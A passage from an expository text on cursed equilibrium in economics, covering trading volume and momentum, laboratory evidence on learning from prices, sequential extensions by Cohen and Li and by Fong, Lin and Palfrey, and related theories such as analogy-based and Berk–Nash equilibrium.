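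x = [(1 − χ)R + χC − p] / (α[(1 − χ)V_R + χV_C]).

p is the price, R is the payoff estimate based on the trader's signal and the price, and C is the estimate based on the signal alone. V_R and V_C are the payoff variances that remain after each inference, and α measures the trader's dislike of risk. If x is negative, the trader sells.

A *cursed-expectations equilibrium* is a rule that assigns each set of signals a price at which these purchases and sales cancel out. Traders can make their demand depend on the price, so they don't have to forecast what others will do, and their only mistake is about what the price reveals.

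Suppose z has a variance of 50 and α is 0.01. A fully cursed trader then buys one share for every dollar by which C exceeds the price. The three traders' estimates are $106, $103 and $100, and their trades cancel out when the price is the average, $103.

| χ | Price | Trader with signal 12 | Trader with signal 6 | Trader with signal 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $104.50 | No trade | No trade | No trade |
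| 0.5 | $103.75 | Buys 1.7 shares | No trade | Sells 1.7 shares |
| 1 | $103.00 | Buys 3 shares | No trade | Sells 3 shares |

### Why private news moves the price too little

Although cursed traders rely more on their own signals than rational traders do, private information moves the price less when traders are cursed, because each signal influences only one trader's estimate.

Let N be the number of traders and k the variance of e divided by the variance of a signal's error. In the example, k is 1. There are three weights to compare:

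- A fully cursed trader gives their own signal a weight of k/(1 + k), or 1/2 in the example.
- A rational trader gives every signal, including their own, a weight of k/(1 + Nk), or 1/4.
- The price among fully cursed traders is the average of their estimates, so each signal's weight in it is k/(1 + k) divided by N, or 1/6.

The last weight is smaller than the rational one whenever there is more than one trader. For other values of χ, everyone who reads the price arrives at the same R, so the price is a weighted average of the rational and fully cursed prices:

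p = 100 + [(1 − χ) · k/(1 + Nk) + χ · k/(N + Nk)] · (s₁ + … + s_N),

where s₁ to s_N are the signals.

Public news has the opposite effect. Suppose all three traders also see a public signal that is as accurate as a private one. A rational trader now averages five equally reliable pieces of evidence, but a fully cursed trader averages only three.

| Evidence | Weight in the rational price | Weight in a fully cursed trader's estimate | Weight in the fully cursed price |
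|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Trader's own signal | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Each other trader's signal | 1/5 | 0 | 1/9 |
| Public signal | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The public signal's weight stays at 1/3 when one averages the estimates, because it is in all of them.

These errors make later price changes predictable. In the example without public news, the price rises from $100 to $103 when the traders receive their signals, but the share pays $104.50 on average. With three fully cursed traders, the rational price always moves one and a half times as far as the actual one, so each dollar of the first rise is followed by another 50 cents on average. At χ = 0.5, it is followed by another 20 cents. Price falls continue in the same way. Harrison Hong and Jeremy Stein had already shown in a 1999 model that such momentum arises when traders follow the news but do not learn from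 prices.

Eyster and colleagues predict that if two shares have risen equally, the one with better public news will tend to do worse afterwards. Public news alone doesn't predict later returns, because cursed traders interpret it correctly.

### Trading volume in large markets

When everyone is fully cursed, a trader's purchases depend on how far their own estimate is from the average estimate. The trader's own estimate makes up half of that average in a market of two, which keeps the gap small, but only 1 percent in a market of 100. The average trader therefore trades more as the market grows, and total volume grows without limit.

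Overconfident traders behave very differently if they read prices correctly. The table compares the average number of shares that each trader buys or sells, using the same numbers as before. The overconfident traders think the error in their own signals has half its true variance, so they treat those signals as twice as precise as they are.

| Traders in the market | Fully cursed | χ = 0.5 | Overconfident |
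|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.82 | 1.54 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 3.78 | 2.38 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.97 | 2.63 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.99 | 2.66 | 0.02 |

With three traders, the overconfident trade as much as the half-cursed. In a market of 1,000, they hardly trade at all. An overconfident trader thinks too highly of one signal but knows that the price combines 999 others, which together are far more informative. All the traders therefore end up with nearly the same estimate. (This result needs some risk like z. Without it, the traders' uncertainty would vanish as fast as their disagreements, and even a tiny disagreement would justify a sizable bet.)

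Cursedness can restore the effect of overconfidence on trading. Traders with both biases do not fully learn from the price, so they keep trading in large markets, and they trade more the more overconfident they are.

Overconfidence and cursedness also affect prices differently. Overconfidence makes prices overreact to private signals, so it predicts reversals, while cursedness predicts momentum. But momentum is weak evidence for cursedness, because prices also underreact if traders learn others' signals from the price and then underrate how accurate those signals are. Eyster and colleagues call such traders *dismissive*. Dismissive traders' volume per head also falls to zero in large markets, unless they think that others' signals are worthless or that others all make similar errors.

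Publishing everyone's signals would be a sharper test. Fully or partly cursed traders would then agree and stop trading, since they can interpret a signal once they see it. Overconfident and dismissive traders would trade as much as before, because they already knew the signals and disagreed about their accuracy.

The test is harder to apply when people also trade to reduce risks they already bear. Rational traders then trade more after the signals are published, because they no longer fear that the other side knows something they don't. Fully cursed traders never had that fear, so they trade less after publication. Slightly cursed traders also trade more, so a rise in volume would not show that everybody reads prices correctly.

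### Would rational traders correct the price?

One objection is that traders could profit from predictable prices. Suppose the trader with the signal of 6 is rational and the other two are still fully cursed. She works out that the share is worth $104.50 and buys 1.2 shares, which raises the price from $103 to $103.60. She does not buy enough to raise it to $104.50, because z makes every share risky.

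More rational traders would do more. In a very large market, anyone who reads the price can work out e, and the example gives these results:

| Share of traders who are rational | Price change, compared with the correct change | Average shares traded per trader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 3.99 |
| 20% | 67% | 4.43 |
| 50% | 83% | 3.73 |
| 90% | 97% | 0.93 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The objection is largely right about prices when rational traders are numerous, but adding a few rational traders increases trading volume. Rational traders buy after the price rises and sell after it falls, and cursed traders take the other side. Eyster and colleagues prove that rational traders gain from these trades and cursed traders lose.

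When all traders are fully cursed, those with more accurate signals trade more. Eyster and colleagues report that these traders can end up worse off because they take too much risk. The model has only one round of trading, so it can't show whether cursed traders would eventually learn from their losses or be driven out of the market by them.

### Do people learn from prices?

In real markets, a share's price falls mechanically when the company pays a dividend. Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti found that individual investors buy on those days, and buy more when the dividend is larger. Eyster and colleagues cite this as consistent with their model, since these buyers seem to see a bargain without asking why the price fell. Some of them, though, may not have known about the dividend.

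In the laboratory, researchers control what traders know. Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder created an asset worth 50, 240 or 490. When it was worth 50, they told half the traders that it was not worth 240 and the other half that it was not worth 490. The two groups could have worked out the value by combining their information. If the three values were equally likely, traders who ignored the price would expect the asset to be worth 270 in the first group and 145 in the second, and the two groups would be willing to trade at prices in between.

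Plott and Sunder reported in 1988 that prices came close to the true value after several rounds. Two later teams repeated the design and found large deviations. One of them, Corgnet, DeSantis and Porter, found that full cursedness fitted both sets of data better than rational expectations did. Overconfidence is an unlikely explanation for the deviations, because the traders' clues were certain. However, *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zhou, 2025) starts from the view that markets can combine information even under difficult conditions.

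Market prices depend on many people's mistakes, so they are an imperfect guide to what each trader infers. *Learning from Unrealized versus Realized Prices* (Ngangoué and Weizsäcker, 2021) compares orders that traders submit before and after they know the price to study individual inferences.

The asset was worth 40 or 220 with equal probability. The first trader received a private signal between 0 and 1, with higher numbers more likely if the asset was worth 220, and bought or sold at a random price. If the first trader bought, the second trader's price was halfway between that random price and 220. If the first trader sold, it was halfway between the random price and 40. The second trader knew this rule and the random price, and also had a private signal.

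Suppose the random price was 130, so the second trader's price is either 175 or 85. With a signal of 0.4, a second trader who ignores what the price reveals values the asset at 112 and buys at 85. But a price of 85 means that the first trader sold. If the first trader acted rationally, the asset is worth 85 on average given that sale alone, and the second trader's own slightly bad signal lowers its expected value further, so the second trader should sell.

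In one treatment, second traders placed an order before knowing their price, while in the other they saw the price and then chose whether to buy or sell. Each treatment ran for 20 rounds with 72 students, half of them second traders. Ngangoué and Weizsäcker looked at the cases in which a trader who ignored the price would choose differently from one who responded optimally to how the first traders actually behaved. They then repeated the comparison with less accurate signals for the second traders, and with an automatic pricing rule in place of the first trader.

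| Version | Choices that ignored the price, price not yet known | Choices that ignored the price, price known |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 37% | 19% |
| Less accurate signals for second traders | 44% | 22% |
| No first trader | 45% | 18% |

Less accurate signals give second traders more reason to learn from the price, but did not reduce their neglect of what it reveals. In another version, second traders considered just one possible price before knowing whether it would apply, and 28 percent of their choices ignored what that price revealed.

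Ngangoué and Weizsäcker also estimated how much weight second traders gave to the information in the price, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 is correct. Traders who did not yet know the price gave this information a weight of 0.60, though the difference from 1 was only marginally significant. Traders who knew the price gave it too much weight, at 1.85.

This difference is hard for the theory to explain, because the two treatments offer the same strategies and payoffs, and a trader with a fixed χ should behave identically in both. The results suggest that investors are more likely to neglect what prices reveal when they place orders in advance at prices that may not arise, as in an auction that opens a day's trading, than when they respond to a quoted price.

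The difference also affected how much later traders could have learned from the price. Ngangoué and Weizsäcker calculated the price that a market maker would set after both trades, assuming that both traders were rational. This price accounted for 21 percent of the variation in the asset's value when second traders ordered in advance, and 27 percent when they knew their price before ordering.

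## How does the idea extend to games with several moves?

The 2005 definition of cursed equilibrium treats a game with several moves as if everyone chose a complete plan at the start, such as "buy if the price is 85, sell if it is 175". What the players see along the way then makes no difference to its predictions, so it can't explain why Ngangoué and Weizsäcker's traders did better when they could see the price.

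Eyster and Rabin knew of this problem, and the bet between Anna and Ben illustrates it. A cursed Anna who can't tell state 2, where she would lose, from state 3, where she would win, overlooks that Ben refuses to bet in state 3. If Ben answers first and Anna hears him agree, she should find it easier to see that the state can't be 3, but under the 2005 definition she makes the same mistake as before. Eyster and Rabin thought this implausible, because "observing actions seems likely to induce more strategic sophistication", as Cohen and Li quote them.

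A second problem is that the predictions depend on where private information comes from. Suppose that a third person, Clara, takes over from chance in picking the state. She earns the same whatever she does, and picks each state a third of the time. Nothing important has changed for Anna and Ben, but in the formal definition a player's type includes only information that comes from chance, not what the player learns by watching someone else move. Ben now has a single type and a single plan, "agree in states 1 and 2, refuse in state 3". Anna correctly predicts this plan, so she refuses the bet even if she is fully cursed. Eyster and Rabin called it "intuitively and psychologically wrong" to treat the two kinds of information differently.

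The definition also excludes some disclosure games, because it requires all types of a player to have the same actions available. Without this requirement, a cursed buyer might have to believe that lemon owners sometimes show certificates that only peach owners have.

Even the names of the actions can change the prediction. Ben's choices could be relabeled as "agree if the bet favors me, otherwise refuse" and the reverse. He then makes the first choice whatever he knows, so there is no link between his choice and his information for Anna to neglect. Cohen and Li note that this relabeling removes the trade, though nobody's options have changed.

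Two similarly named later theories address different parts of this list: Cohen and Li's *sequential cursed equilibrium* and Fong, Lin and Palfrey's *cursed sequential equilibrium*. Both start from *sequential equilibrium*, the standard concept for games with several moves, in which players choose well and update their beliefs correctly at every point. Both reduce to it when χ is 0.

### Learning from what has already happened

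Cohen and Li's players learn from events they have observed but neglect what they could infer from hypothetical events.

To define this, Cohen and Li sort the situations in which a player might have to move into groups called *coarse sets*. Two situations can belong to the same coarse set if the player has the same actions available in both and took the same actions on the way there. All the situations in which Ben might have to answer form one coarse set, whatever the state. A player following a *coarse strategy* behaves the same way throughout each coarse set.

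A fully cursed player acts as if everyone else follows a coarse strategy. The frequencies in that strategy are correct given everything the player knows at that moment, including others' earlier moves. Chance moves are never grouped, so the player also draws the right conclusions about them from what has happened.

When Anna and Ben answer simultaneously, Anna knows only that the state is 2 or 3, so she makes the same mistake as in the 2005 theory. When Ben answers first, Anna knows that he has agreed. He does so only in state 2, so she concludes that the state is 2 and refuses. If Clara picks the state, Ben's situations still form one coarse set, so Anna can make the same mistake again in the simultaneous game.

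Players may regret what they did before they had this information. In one of Cohen and Li's examples, Groucho Marx can apply to a club. With probability 1/3 he would dislike being a member, which would cost him 2, and with probability 2/3 he would gain 2. The club accepts him only in the first case. He expects acceptance one time in three but treats it as unrelated to whether he would like the club, so applying seems to be worth

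1/3 × (1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × 2) = 2/9.

Groucho applies. If the club accepts him, he realizes what that means and resigns, losing 1 unit of payoff. Under the 2005 definition, a fully cursed Groucho would stay.

To handle events that never happen in equilibrium, Cohen and Li assume that players occasionally make every possible move by mistake, and let the probability of these mistakes shrink to zero. They prove that every finite game has a sequential cursed equilibrium. In their version for partly cursed players, each player puts weight χ on the coarse picture and 1 − χ on the correct one.

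### Sealed bids, rising prices and falling prices

Bidders in open auctions observe some of what they would otherwise have to imagine. In an English auction the price rises, and in a *Dutch auction* it falls until someone claims the object. Because the price moves continuously, Cohen and Li adapt their concept to these auctions and call the result *clock cursed equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, a bidder conditions on everything the price has revealed so far, but not on what winning at a later price would reveal.

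In Avery and Kagel's auction, two bidders each have a signal between $1 and $4, and the object is worth the sum of the two signals. In the sealed-bid second-price version, a fully cursed bidder with signal x bids x + 2.5.

In an English auction, the price has to pass the points at which rivals with lower signals would have quit. If the rival is still there when a bidder with signal x is about to quit, the rival's signal must be at least x. It is then (x + 4)/2 on average, so the bidder quits at

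x + (x + 4)/2 = 1.5x + 2.

The bidder has drawn the correct conclusion from the fact that the rival is still bidding. The remaining mistake is to ignore that the rival's signal would be exactly x if the rival quit at this price. A rational bidder accounts for this and quits at 2x.

In a Dutch auction, by contrast, if the price has fallen to the point where a bidder with signal x would claim the object, the rival's signal can't be above x. The object then seems worth x + (x + 1)/2, or 1.5x + 0.5. In a sealed first-price auction, a fully cursed bidder would value it at x + 2.5. In both auctions, the bidder bids below this value to leave some profit. For these signals, Cohen and Li's formula sets the bid at the average value that bidders with lower signals would assign, which is 0.75x + 1.25 in the Dutch auction and 0.5x + 3 in the sealed one.

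| Auction and bidders | Bid at $1 | Bid at $2.50 | Bid at $4 | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, fully cursed | $3.50 | $5.00 | $6.50 | $4.50 |
| English, fully cursed | $3.50 | $5.75 | $8.00 | $5.00 |
| Second-price or English, rational | $2.00 | $5.00 | $8.00 | $4.00 |
| First-price, fully cursed | $3.50 | $4.25 | $5.00 | $4.50 |
| Dutch, fully cursed | $2.00 | $3.13 | $4.25 | $3.50 |
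| First-price or Dutch, rational | $2.00 | $3.50 | $5.00 | $4.00 |

The object is worth $5 on average. The rising price makes cursed bidders bid more and reduces the winner's average profit to zero, while the falling price makes them bid less than rational bidders would. Opening the auction therefore doesn't simply make cursed bidders more rational.

An English auction with many bidders protects them from the winner's curse if they can see one another quit, because each departure reveals a signal. When only two bidders remain, the one who quits first bases the final price on their own signal, the signals of everyone who has left, and the fact that the last rival's signal is at least as high as theirs. This information is correct, so the price is right on average and the winner breaks even. Cohen and Li state the result for large numbers of bidders, but the argument holds for any number.

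This agrees with an experiment published in 1996 by Dan Levin, John Kagel and Jean-François Richard, in which bidders in English auctions overcame most of the winner's curse by using the prices at which others dropped out. The finding counts against full cursedness as Eyster and Rabin defined it, since their fully cursed bidders would learn nothing from seeing rivals quit. It is weaker evidence that people reason better about what they can see, because bidders in sealed auctions don't get this information, so even rational bidders would behave differently in the two formats.

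Dutch and first-price auctions make a fairer comparison. A bidder in a Dutch auction can learn only that nobody has claimed the object yet, and a sealed bid matters only if nobody has bid more. Rational bidders therefore bid the same in both, as do cursed bidders under the 2005 definition. Levin, James Peck and Asen Ivanov reported in 2016 that bids were lower in the Dutch auction, as Cohen and Li's theory predicts. The theory predicts no such difference with private values, so a private-value version would show whether the falling price affects bidders in some other way.

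A third prediction is that fully cursed bidders bid more in a silent English auction, where they can't see others quit, than in a sealed second-price auction. Nobody had tested this when Cohen and Li wrote. They think the silent auction is a plausible model of sales at Christie's and Sotheby's, where many people bid by secret gestures.

### Beliefs that change too slowly

Fong and colleagues apply the original idea, that people neglect the link between actions and types, again at every stage. They study games in which everyone sees all the moves made so far. Each player has a *behavioral strategy*, which specifies what to do at each stage given the player's type and those moves, instead of one plan for the whole game.

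At every stage, a cursed player partly believes that all of the others' types will act alike at that stage. After seeing what they do, the player updates by Bayes' rule using this mistaken belief. Fong and colleagues show that the result is

new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × correct update of the old belief.

For a single move, this is Eyster and Rabin's Lemma 1. With several moves, the old belief is what the player believed just before the latest move, which may already be wrong. After k moves, the player still gives every possibility at least χᵏ times its original probability.

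*A Comparison of Cursed Sequential Equilibrium and Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) illustrates this with a broadcaster who knows whether the state of the world is good or bad and always announces the truth. The two states are equally likely at first, and after k announcements that the state is good, a cursed listener believes it is good with probability 1 − χᵏ/2.

| Announcements of "good" | Belief at χ = 0 | Belief at χ = 0.5 | Belief at χ = 0.8 |
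|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 60% |
| 2 | 100% | 88% | 68% |
| 5 | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| 10 | 100% | 99.95% | 95% |

The broadcaster always repeats the first announcement, so the second contains nothing new, but a cursed listener still finds it informative. After hearing "good" once, a listener with χ = 0.8 thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the broadcaster will say "bad" next time. Cohen and Li's players, whatever their χ, are certain after the first announcement that the second will be the same.

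### Talk and votes when values are private

Slow updating can cause mistakes even when values are private, a case in which the 2005 definition predicts none. Fong and colleagues study a group deciding whether to pay for a public good. Suppose the good is worth 1 to each of two neighbors if both contribute. Each neighbor's cost of contributing is private and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. A contribution is wasted if the other neighbor doesn't contribute.

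Before deciding whether to contribute, each neighbor can send a free message saying yes or no. Rational neighbors can say yes when their cost is below 1 and contribute if both have said yes. This is an equilibrium for every χ under the 2005 definition, because "say yes, then contribute" is a single plan and even a fully cursed neighbor knows how often people follow it.

In cursed sequential equilibrium, a neighbor who hears yes doesn't fully infer that the other has a low cost. Suppose that people say yes, and later contribute, when their cost is below C. After hearing yes, a cursed neighbor thinks the other will contribute with probability 1 − χ + χC/2. Contributing is worthwhile only if one's own cost is below this probability, so

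C = 1 − χ + χC/2, or C = (1 − χ)/(1 − χ/2).

With χ = 0.5, the cutoff falls from 1 to 2/3, and the chance of getting the good falls from 25 percent to 11 percent. If the neighbors are fully cursed, talking doesn't help.

The same separation between stages affects committees that vote in sequence. In the working-paper version, Fong and colleagues analyze a game that Peter Ordeshook and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1988, in which three voters choose between two options and then put the winner against a third. Suppose the first vote is between a pool and a library, and the second is between the winner and building nothing. Each voter is equally likely to have any of three rankings:

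- pool, library, nothing
- library, nothing, pool
- nothing, pool, library

For example, a voter with the first ranking might value the pool at 1, the library at 0.6 and building neither at 0. In the final vote, honest voting is best for everyone. In the first vote, her choice matters only if the other two voters split. If they vote honestly, the one who votes for the library has the second ranking, and the one who votes for the pool is equally likely to have the first or the third. The pool would then win the final vote half the time, giving her 0.5 on average, while the library would always win, giving her 0.6. A rational voter therefore votes for the library in the first vote, although she prefers the pool.

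A fully cursed voter thinks that people's first-round votes don't predict their second-round votes. She therefore believes the pool would win unless both other voters prefer nothing to a pool, which gives it a chance of 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. She believes the library's chance is 1 − (1/3)² = 8/9, so it is worth 0.6 × 8/9 = 0.53 to her. The pool is worth more, at 0.56, so she votes honestly. For partly cursed voters, honest voting is an equilibrium in this example when χ is at least 9/11.

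Fong and colleagues point out that inexperienced voters in several experiments, including one by Catherine Eckel and Charles Holt in 1989, mostly voted honestly in such sequences when they didn't know the others' preferences. The 2005 definition can't explain this, and neither can Cohen and Li's theory in the example. The coarse sets in that theory never combine situations that a voter reached by casting different first votes, so even a fully cursed voter knows how often people who voted for the pool will support it again. But people who never thought about the second vote would also vote honestly in the first, so these experiments only modestly support slow updating.

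Fong and colleagues apply their theory to several other games. In the *centipede game*, players take turns choosing whether to stop or pass, and selfish players can gain by imitating altruists who always pass. In the *dirty faces game*, people see one another's faces but not their own, and must infer from what others do whether their own is dirty. Cursed players make this inference too slowly, and Fong and colleagues interpret some of the errors in experiments as a failure to coordinate on how fast to learn. The published version also applies the theory to a monopolist selling a durable good.

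### One crisis, two predictions

A game of crisis bargaining shows how the two theories differ. Fong and colleagues suppose that one country is strong or weak with equal probability and knows which. It can threaten a rival or do nothing. If it does nothing, both countries get 0. If it makes a threat, the rival can escalate or concede, and conceding gives the rival −1 and the first country 1. If the rival escalates, the first country can attack or back down, and backing down gives it −1 and the rival 1. An attack gives the first country 2 and the rival −2 if the first country is strong, and the reverse if it is weak.

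If the rival escalates, a strong country attacks and a weak one backs down. A strong country therefore always threatens. A weak country wants to threaten only if the rival concedes at least half the time. In the rational equilibrium, weak countries threaten half the time, so a threat comes from a strong country with probability 2/3. Escalating is then worth, to the rival, 2/3 × (−2) + 1/3 × 1 = −1, the same as conceding, and the rival escalates half the time.

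Suppose now that the rival is fully cursed. In Fong and colleagues' theory, it learns nothing from the threat and still thinks the other country is strong with probability 1/2. It also thinks that either type would attack half the time. Escalating therefore seems to be worth

1/4 × (−2) + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2,

so it always escalates. Weak countries foresee this and never threaten. Every threat now comes from a strong country, and every threat leads to war.

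In Cohen and Li's theory, the rival correctly infers how likely it is that a country making a threat is strong. If only strong countries threatened, the rival would know this and concede, so weak countries would start threatening too. But the rival wrongly thinks a weak country is as likely as a strong one to attack on the next move. Because the rival would benefit from an attack by a weak country, this mistake makes escalation look more attractive than it is. Weak countries respond by threatening less often, until the rival is again willing to concede half the time.

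| Theory | χ | Weak country threatens | Rival escalates after a threat | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential equilibrium | 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Cohen and Li | 0.3 | 35% | 50% | 25% |
| Cohen and Li | 1 | 19% | 50% | 25% |
| Fong and colleagues | 0.3 | 18% | 50% | 25% |
| Fong and colleagues | 1 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

How often weak countries threaten would not be enough to tell the theories apart, because a rate of about 18 percent fits both a fully cursed rival in one theory and a mildly cursed rival in the other. The rival's behavior is more useful. In Fong and colleagues' theory, the rival always escalates once χ is above about 0.45, while in Cohen and Li's, the rival escalates half the time at every χ.

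### What each theory gives up

| Version of Anna and Ben's bet | Eyster and Rabin, χ = 1 | Cohen and Li, χ = 1 | Fong and colleagues, χ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer simultaneously | Trade | Trade | Trade |
| Ben answers first | Trade | No trade | Trade |
| Clara picks the state | No trade | Trade possible | Not covered |

Cohen and Li's theory solves both problems that the bet illustrates. It also covers information that players choose to acquire, and auctions in which people first decide whether to enter. Fong and colleagues' theory covers only games in which chance determines the private information and everyone sees every move. Under their theory, Anna needs the same χ to accept the bet whether or not she has heard Ben's answer, so it doesn't explain why seeing an action might help.

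In exchange, Fong and colleagues avoid a strange feature of Cohen and Li's theory, that people can overlook their own influence on others. Suppose you choose between two cafés, and a friend sees your choice and wants to join you. Meeting at the better café is worth 2 to each of you, and meeting at the worse one is worth 1. If you end up alone at the better café, you get 0. There is no private information, so in Fong and colleagues' theory you go to the better café. In Cohen and Li's, you may go to the worse one because you think your friend will go there whatever you do. Fong and colleagues show that going to the worse café can be an equilibrium whenever χ is at least 1/2.

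The mistake depends on how you name your friend's actions. If they are "go to the better café" and "go to the worse café", your friend acts differently depending on where you are, and you overlook this. If they are "join" and "don't join", your friend always joins, so you have nothing to overlook. Cohen and Li recommend using the conventional names for actions, such as bid amounts. They also offer a variant, *causal sequential cursed equilibrium*, in which players understand how their own actions affect what others do.

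When everyone moves only once, Fong and colleagues' concept coincides with Eyster and Rabin's, while Cohen and Li's coincides with independently cursed equilibrium. The theories can therefore differ even in these games if there are at least three players.

### Which theory fits the experiments?

Cohen and Li's main evidence comes from experiments on voting, trading and bidding in which people who had observed an event did better than people who had to imagine it. There is similar evidence from the compromise game, where second movers fought more often than first movers. Cohen and Li also consider a 2025 auction study by Nagel, Niederle and Vespa consistent with their theory. Fong and colleagues' theory predicts no such improvement in the voting and trading experiments.

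But people don't always learn correctly from what they observe. For example, buyers overpaid for objects whose value the seller had concealed. Fong and colleagues find further support in a signaling experiment that Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt published in 1993. It compared two games in which standard theory predicts the same behavior. In later rounds, one type of sender chose a particular message 97 percent of the time in the first game and never in the second. Brandts and Holt suggested that senders expected receivers to be naive and learn nothing from the message. Highly cursed receivers would be naive in this way.

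This result does not favor Fong and colleagues' theory over Cohen and Li's, though. In Cohen and Li's theory, a fully cursed sender expects the same response to either message, so with Brandts and Holt's payoffs, this sender would also choose the first message in one game and the second in the other. The senders' choices alone therefore can't show whether receivers fail to learn from messages or senders fail to see that messages affect the response.

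More direct tests of Fong and colleagues' theory have begun to appear. Tan (2025) applies it to a takeover game and predicts that how much information players transmit depends on the size of the stakes and on how unequal their information is. Tan tests these predictions in two experiments, which also examine whether experience in different roles changes how cursed people are.

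## What other theories explain the same behaviour?

Cursed equilibrium assumes that players correctly predict how often others take each action. Players usually need experience to learn this, and Cohen and Li ask why the same experience wouldn't also teach them that their mistakes are losing them money. Some rival theories explain how players could miss these mistakes, while others drop the assumption of correct predictions.

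### Could people learn to be cursed?

In Eyster and Rabin's account of learning, newcomers may see past bids but not the winners' profits. If they understand who might know what but ignore others' incentives, they will learn only how often people take each action, which makes them fully cursed.

The story works best when players' types are independent. If bidders' signals are correlated, a bidder also has to learn how rivals bid when her own signal is high and how they bid when it is low, which a public list of past bids doesn't show. Eyster and Rabin doubt that any similar story would produce values of χ between 0 and 1. Crawford and Iriberri explain that once people realize there may be a relationship to look for, they have no obvious reason to account for only part of it.

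Most of the relevant auction experiments don't fit this explanation either, because subjects saw everyone's bids and signals after each round. Crawford and Iriberri suggest that even experienced subjects may compare the winner's signal and bid with the object's value without looking for anything like the winner's curse.

The economist Drew Fudenberg objected in 2006 that cursedness typically declines with experience, which, as Cohen and Li quote him, "suggests that the curse, while real, is not an equilibrium phenomenon". Beginners have had little chance to learn how others act, and by the time players have learned this, they are less cursed. Cohen and Li add that people often face these situations only once, since a company or an offshore tract may be sold a single time.

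The objection is strong but not decisive, because even very experienced bidders earned less than half of the equilibrium profit in Kagel and Richard's study. Still, it means that a theory of cursed beginners needs a different account of what beginners expect from each other.

### Sorting situations into categories

People may know only how others behave on average because they sort situations into broad categories. In *Analogy-based expectation equilibrium*, Jehiel (2005) assumed that players bundle the points at which others move into *analogy classes* and learn only the average behavior in each class. In *Revisiting games of incomplete information with analogy-based expectations*, Jehiel and Koessler (2008) applied the idea to games with private information, where players bundle states of the world and respond to the opponent's average strategy in each class.

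This produces fully cursed equilibrium if players bundle exactly the states they can't tell apart. The car buyer can't tell the cars apart, so he bundles them all together and learns only that half of the owners sell.

Finer classes produce smaller errors. Suppose four equally common kinds of car are worth $0, $600, $1,400 and $2,000 to their owners, and 50% more to the buyer. At a price of $700, only owners of the $0 and $600 cars sell.

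| How the buyer sorts the cars | Share of owners expected to sell, from the cheapest kind to the dearest | What a car on offer seems worth to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind separately | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | $450 |
| The middle two together | 100%, 50%, 50%, 0% | $750 |
| All together | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | $1,500 |

All three buyers correctly expect half of the owners to sell. The buyer who bundles the middle two kinds buys at $700 and loses $250 on average. A cursed buyer with a χ of 0.29 would value the car at about the same amount as this buyer does.

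The two buyers behave differently if the price falls to $300, when only the worthless cars are for sale. The buyer who bundles the middle two kinds now sees that neither is for sale, and correctly refuses to buy. The cursed buyer still gives some weight to the value of an average car, so values the one on offer at about $430 and buys it.

Categories can also cause mistakes in games without private information. Suppose a shop owner earns 5 if she and her rival both keep their prices unchanged. If she cuts her prices, he starts a price war and she earns 2. She would earn 1 if he started a war when she hadn't cut her prices, but he never does this. An owner who always cuts her prices has seen only price wars. If she also doesn't distinguish how he reacts to a cut from how he reacts to no cut, she expects a war whatever she does, so she continues to cut her prices to earn 2 rather than 1. The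 2005 version of cursed equilibrium doesn't predict this mistake.

The theory's weakness is that the modeller has to choose the analogy classes. Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-based expectation equilibrium and related concepts*, notes that essentially all applications so far take them as given. Eyster and Rabin don't think this is a very strong criticism, because economists already use judgment to decide what the players in a model know. But they prefer χ because it requires less judgment about each game. The freedom to choose classes also makes it easier to fit a result after seeing it.

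### Learning only from completed deals

Eyster and Rabin's cursed buyer knows how good the average car or firm is. Buyers in real markets may have to learn this from their own purchases, which are not a random sample. Esponda (2008), in *Behavioral Equilibrium in Economies with Adverse Selection*, studies naive players whose beliefs about values and about others' strategies must be consistent with each other in equilibrium.

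The takeover game, in which a firm is worth γ times as much to the buyer as to its owners, shows the difference this can make. Suppose a naive buyer has been offering b* and finds out only what the purchased firms are worth. Those firms are worth γb*/2 to the buyer on average. The buyer takes this as the value of any firm and chooses the offer b that maximizes

b(γb*/2 − b),

which is γb*/4. In equilibrium, this has to equal b*. For any γ below 4, the only solution is an offer of zero.

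When γ is 2.5, a fully cursed buyer offers 0.625. If Esponda's buyer starts there, the purchased firms are worth 0.78 on average, so the next offer is 0.39. That offer attracts worse firms, so the following offer drops to 0.24, and offers keep falling until trade stops. Esponda concludes, contrary to the earlier literature, that adverse selection becomes worse when naive players neglect selection. In the cursed version with γ at 1.5, naive buyers instead trade too much.

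The same calculation for Holt and Sherman's version, in which the worst firm is worth X to its owners, gives an offer of 1.4X.

| Firm's value to its owners | Fully cursed offer | Offer in Esponda's equilibrium | Average offer observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 to $6.00 | $3.56 | $2.10 | $3.78 |
| $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.81 | $0.70 | $0.74 |
| $1.00 to $3.00 | $2.00 | $1.40 | $2.03 |

Esponda's equilibrium predicts offers that are far too low in two of the three treatments. But this is not a fair test, because Holt and Sherman told their subjects the range of values, so the subjects didn't need to learn the average from their purchases. The theory is more relevant to markets where people can learn only from their own deals.

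People seem to find biased samples hard to interpret. Esponda and Vespa (2018), in *Endogenous sample selection*, gave subjects biased data and all the information needed to correct for the bias. Almost none behaved optimally.

### Wrong models that fit the data best

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, offer a framework that includes both fully cursed equilibrium and analogy-based expectation equilibrium. Each player considers a limited set of models of the world, and the true one may not be among them. In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, players believe the models in their set that best fit what they observe, and act optimally given that belief. If Q(y) is the true probability of an observation y and Q_θ(y) is its probability under model θ, the best-fitting model is the one with the smallest value of

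∑ Q(y) log [Q(y)/Q_θ(y)],

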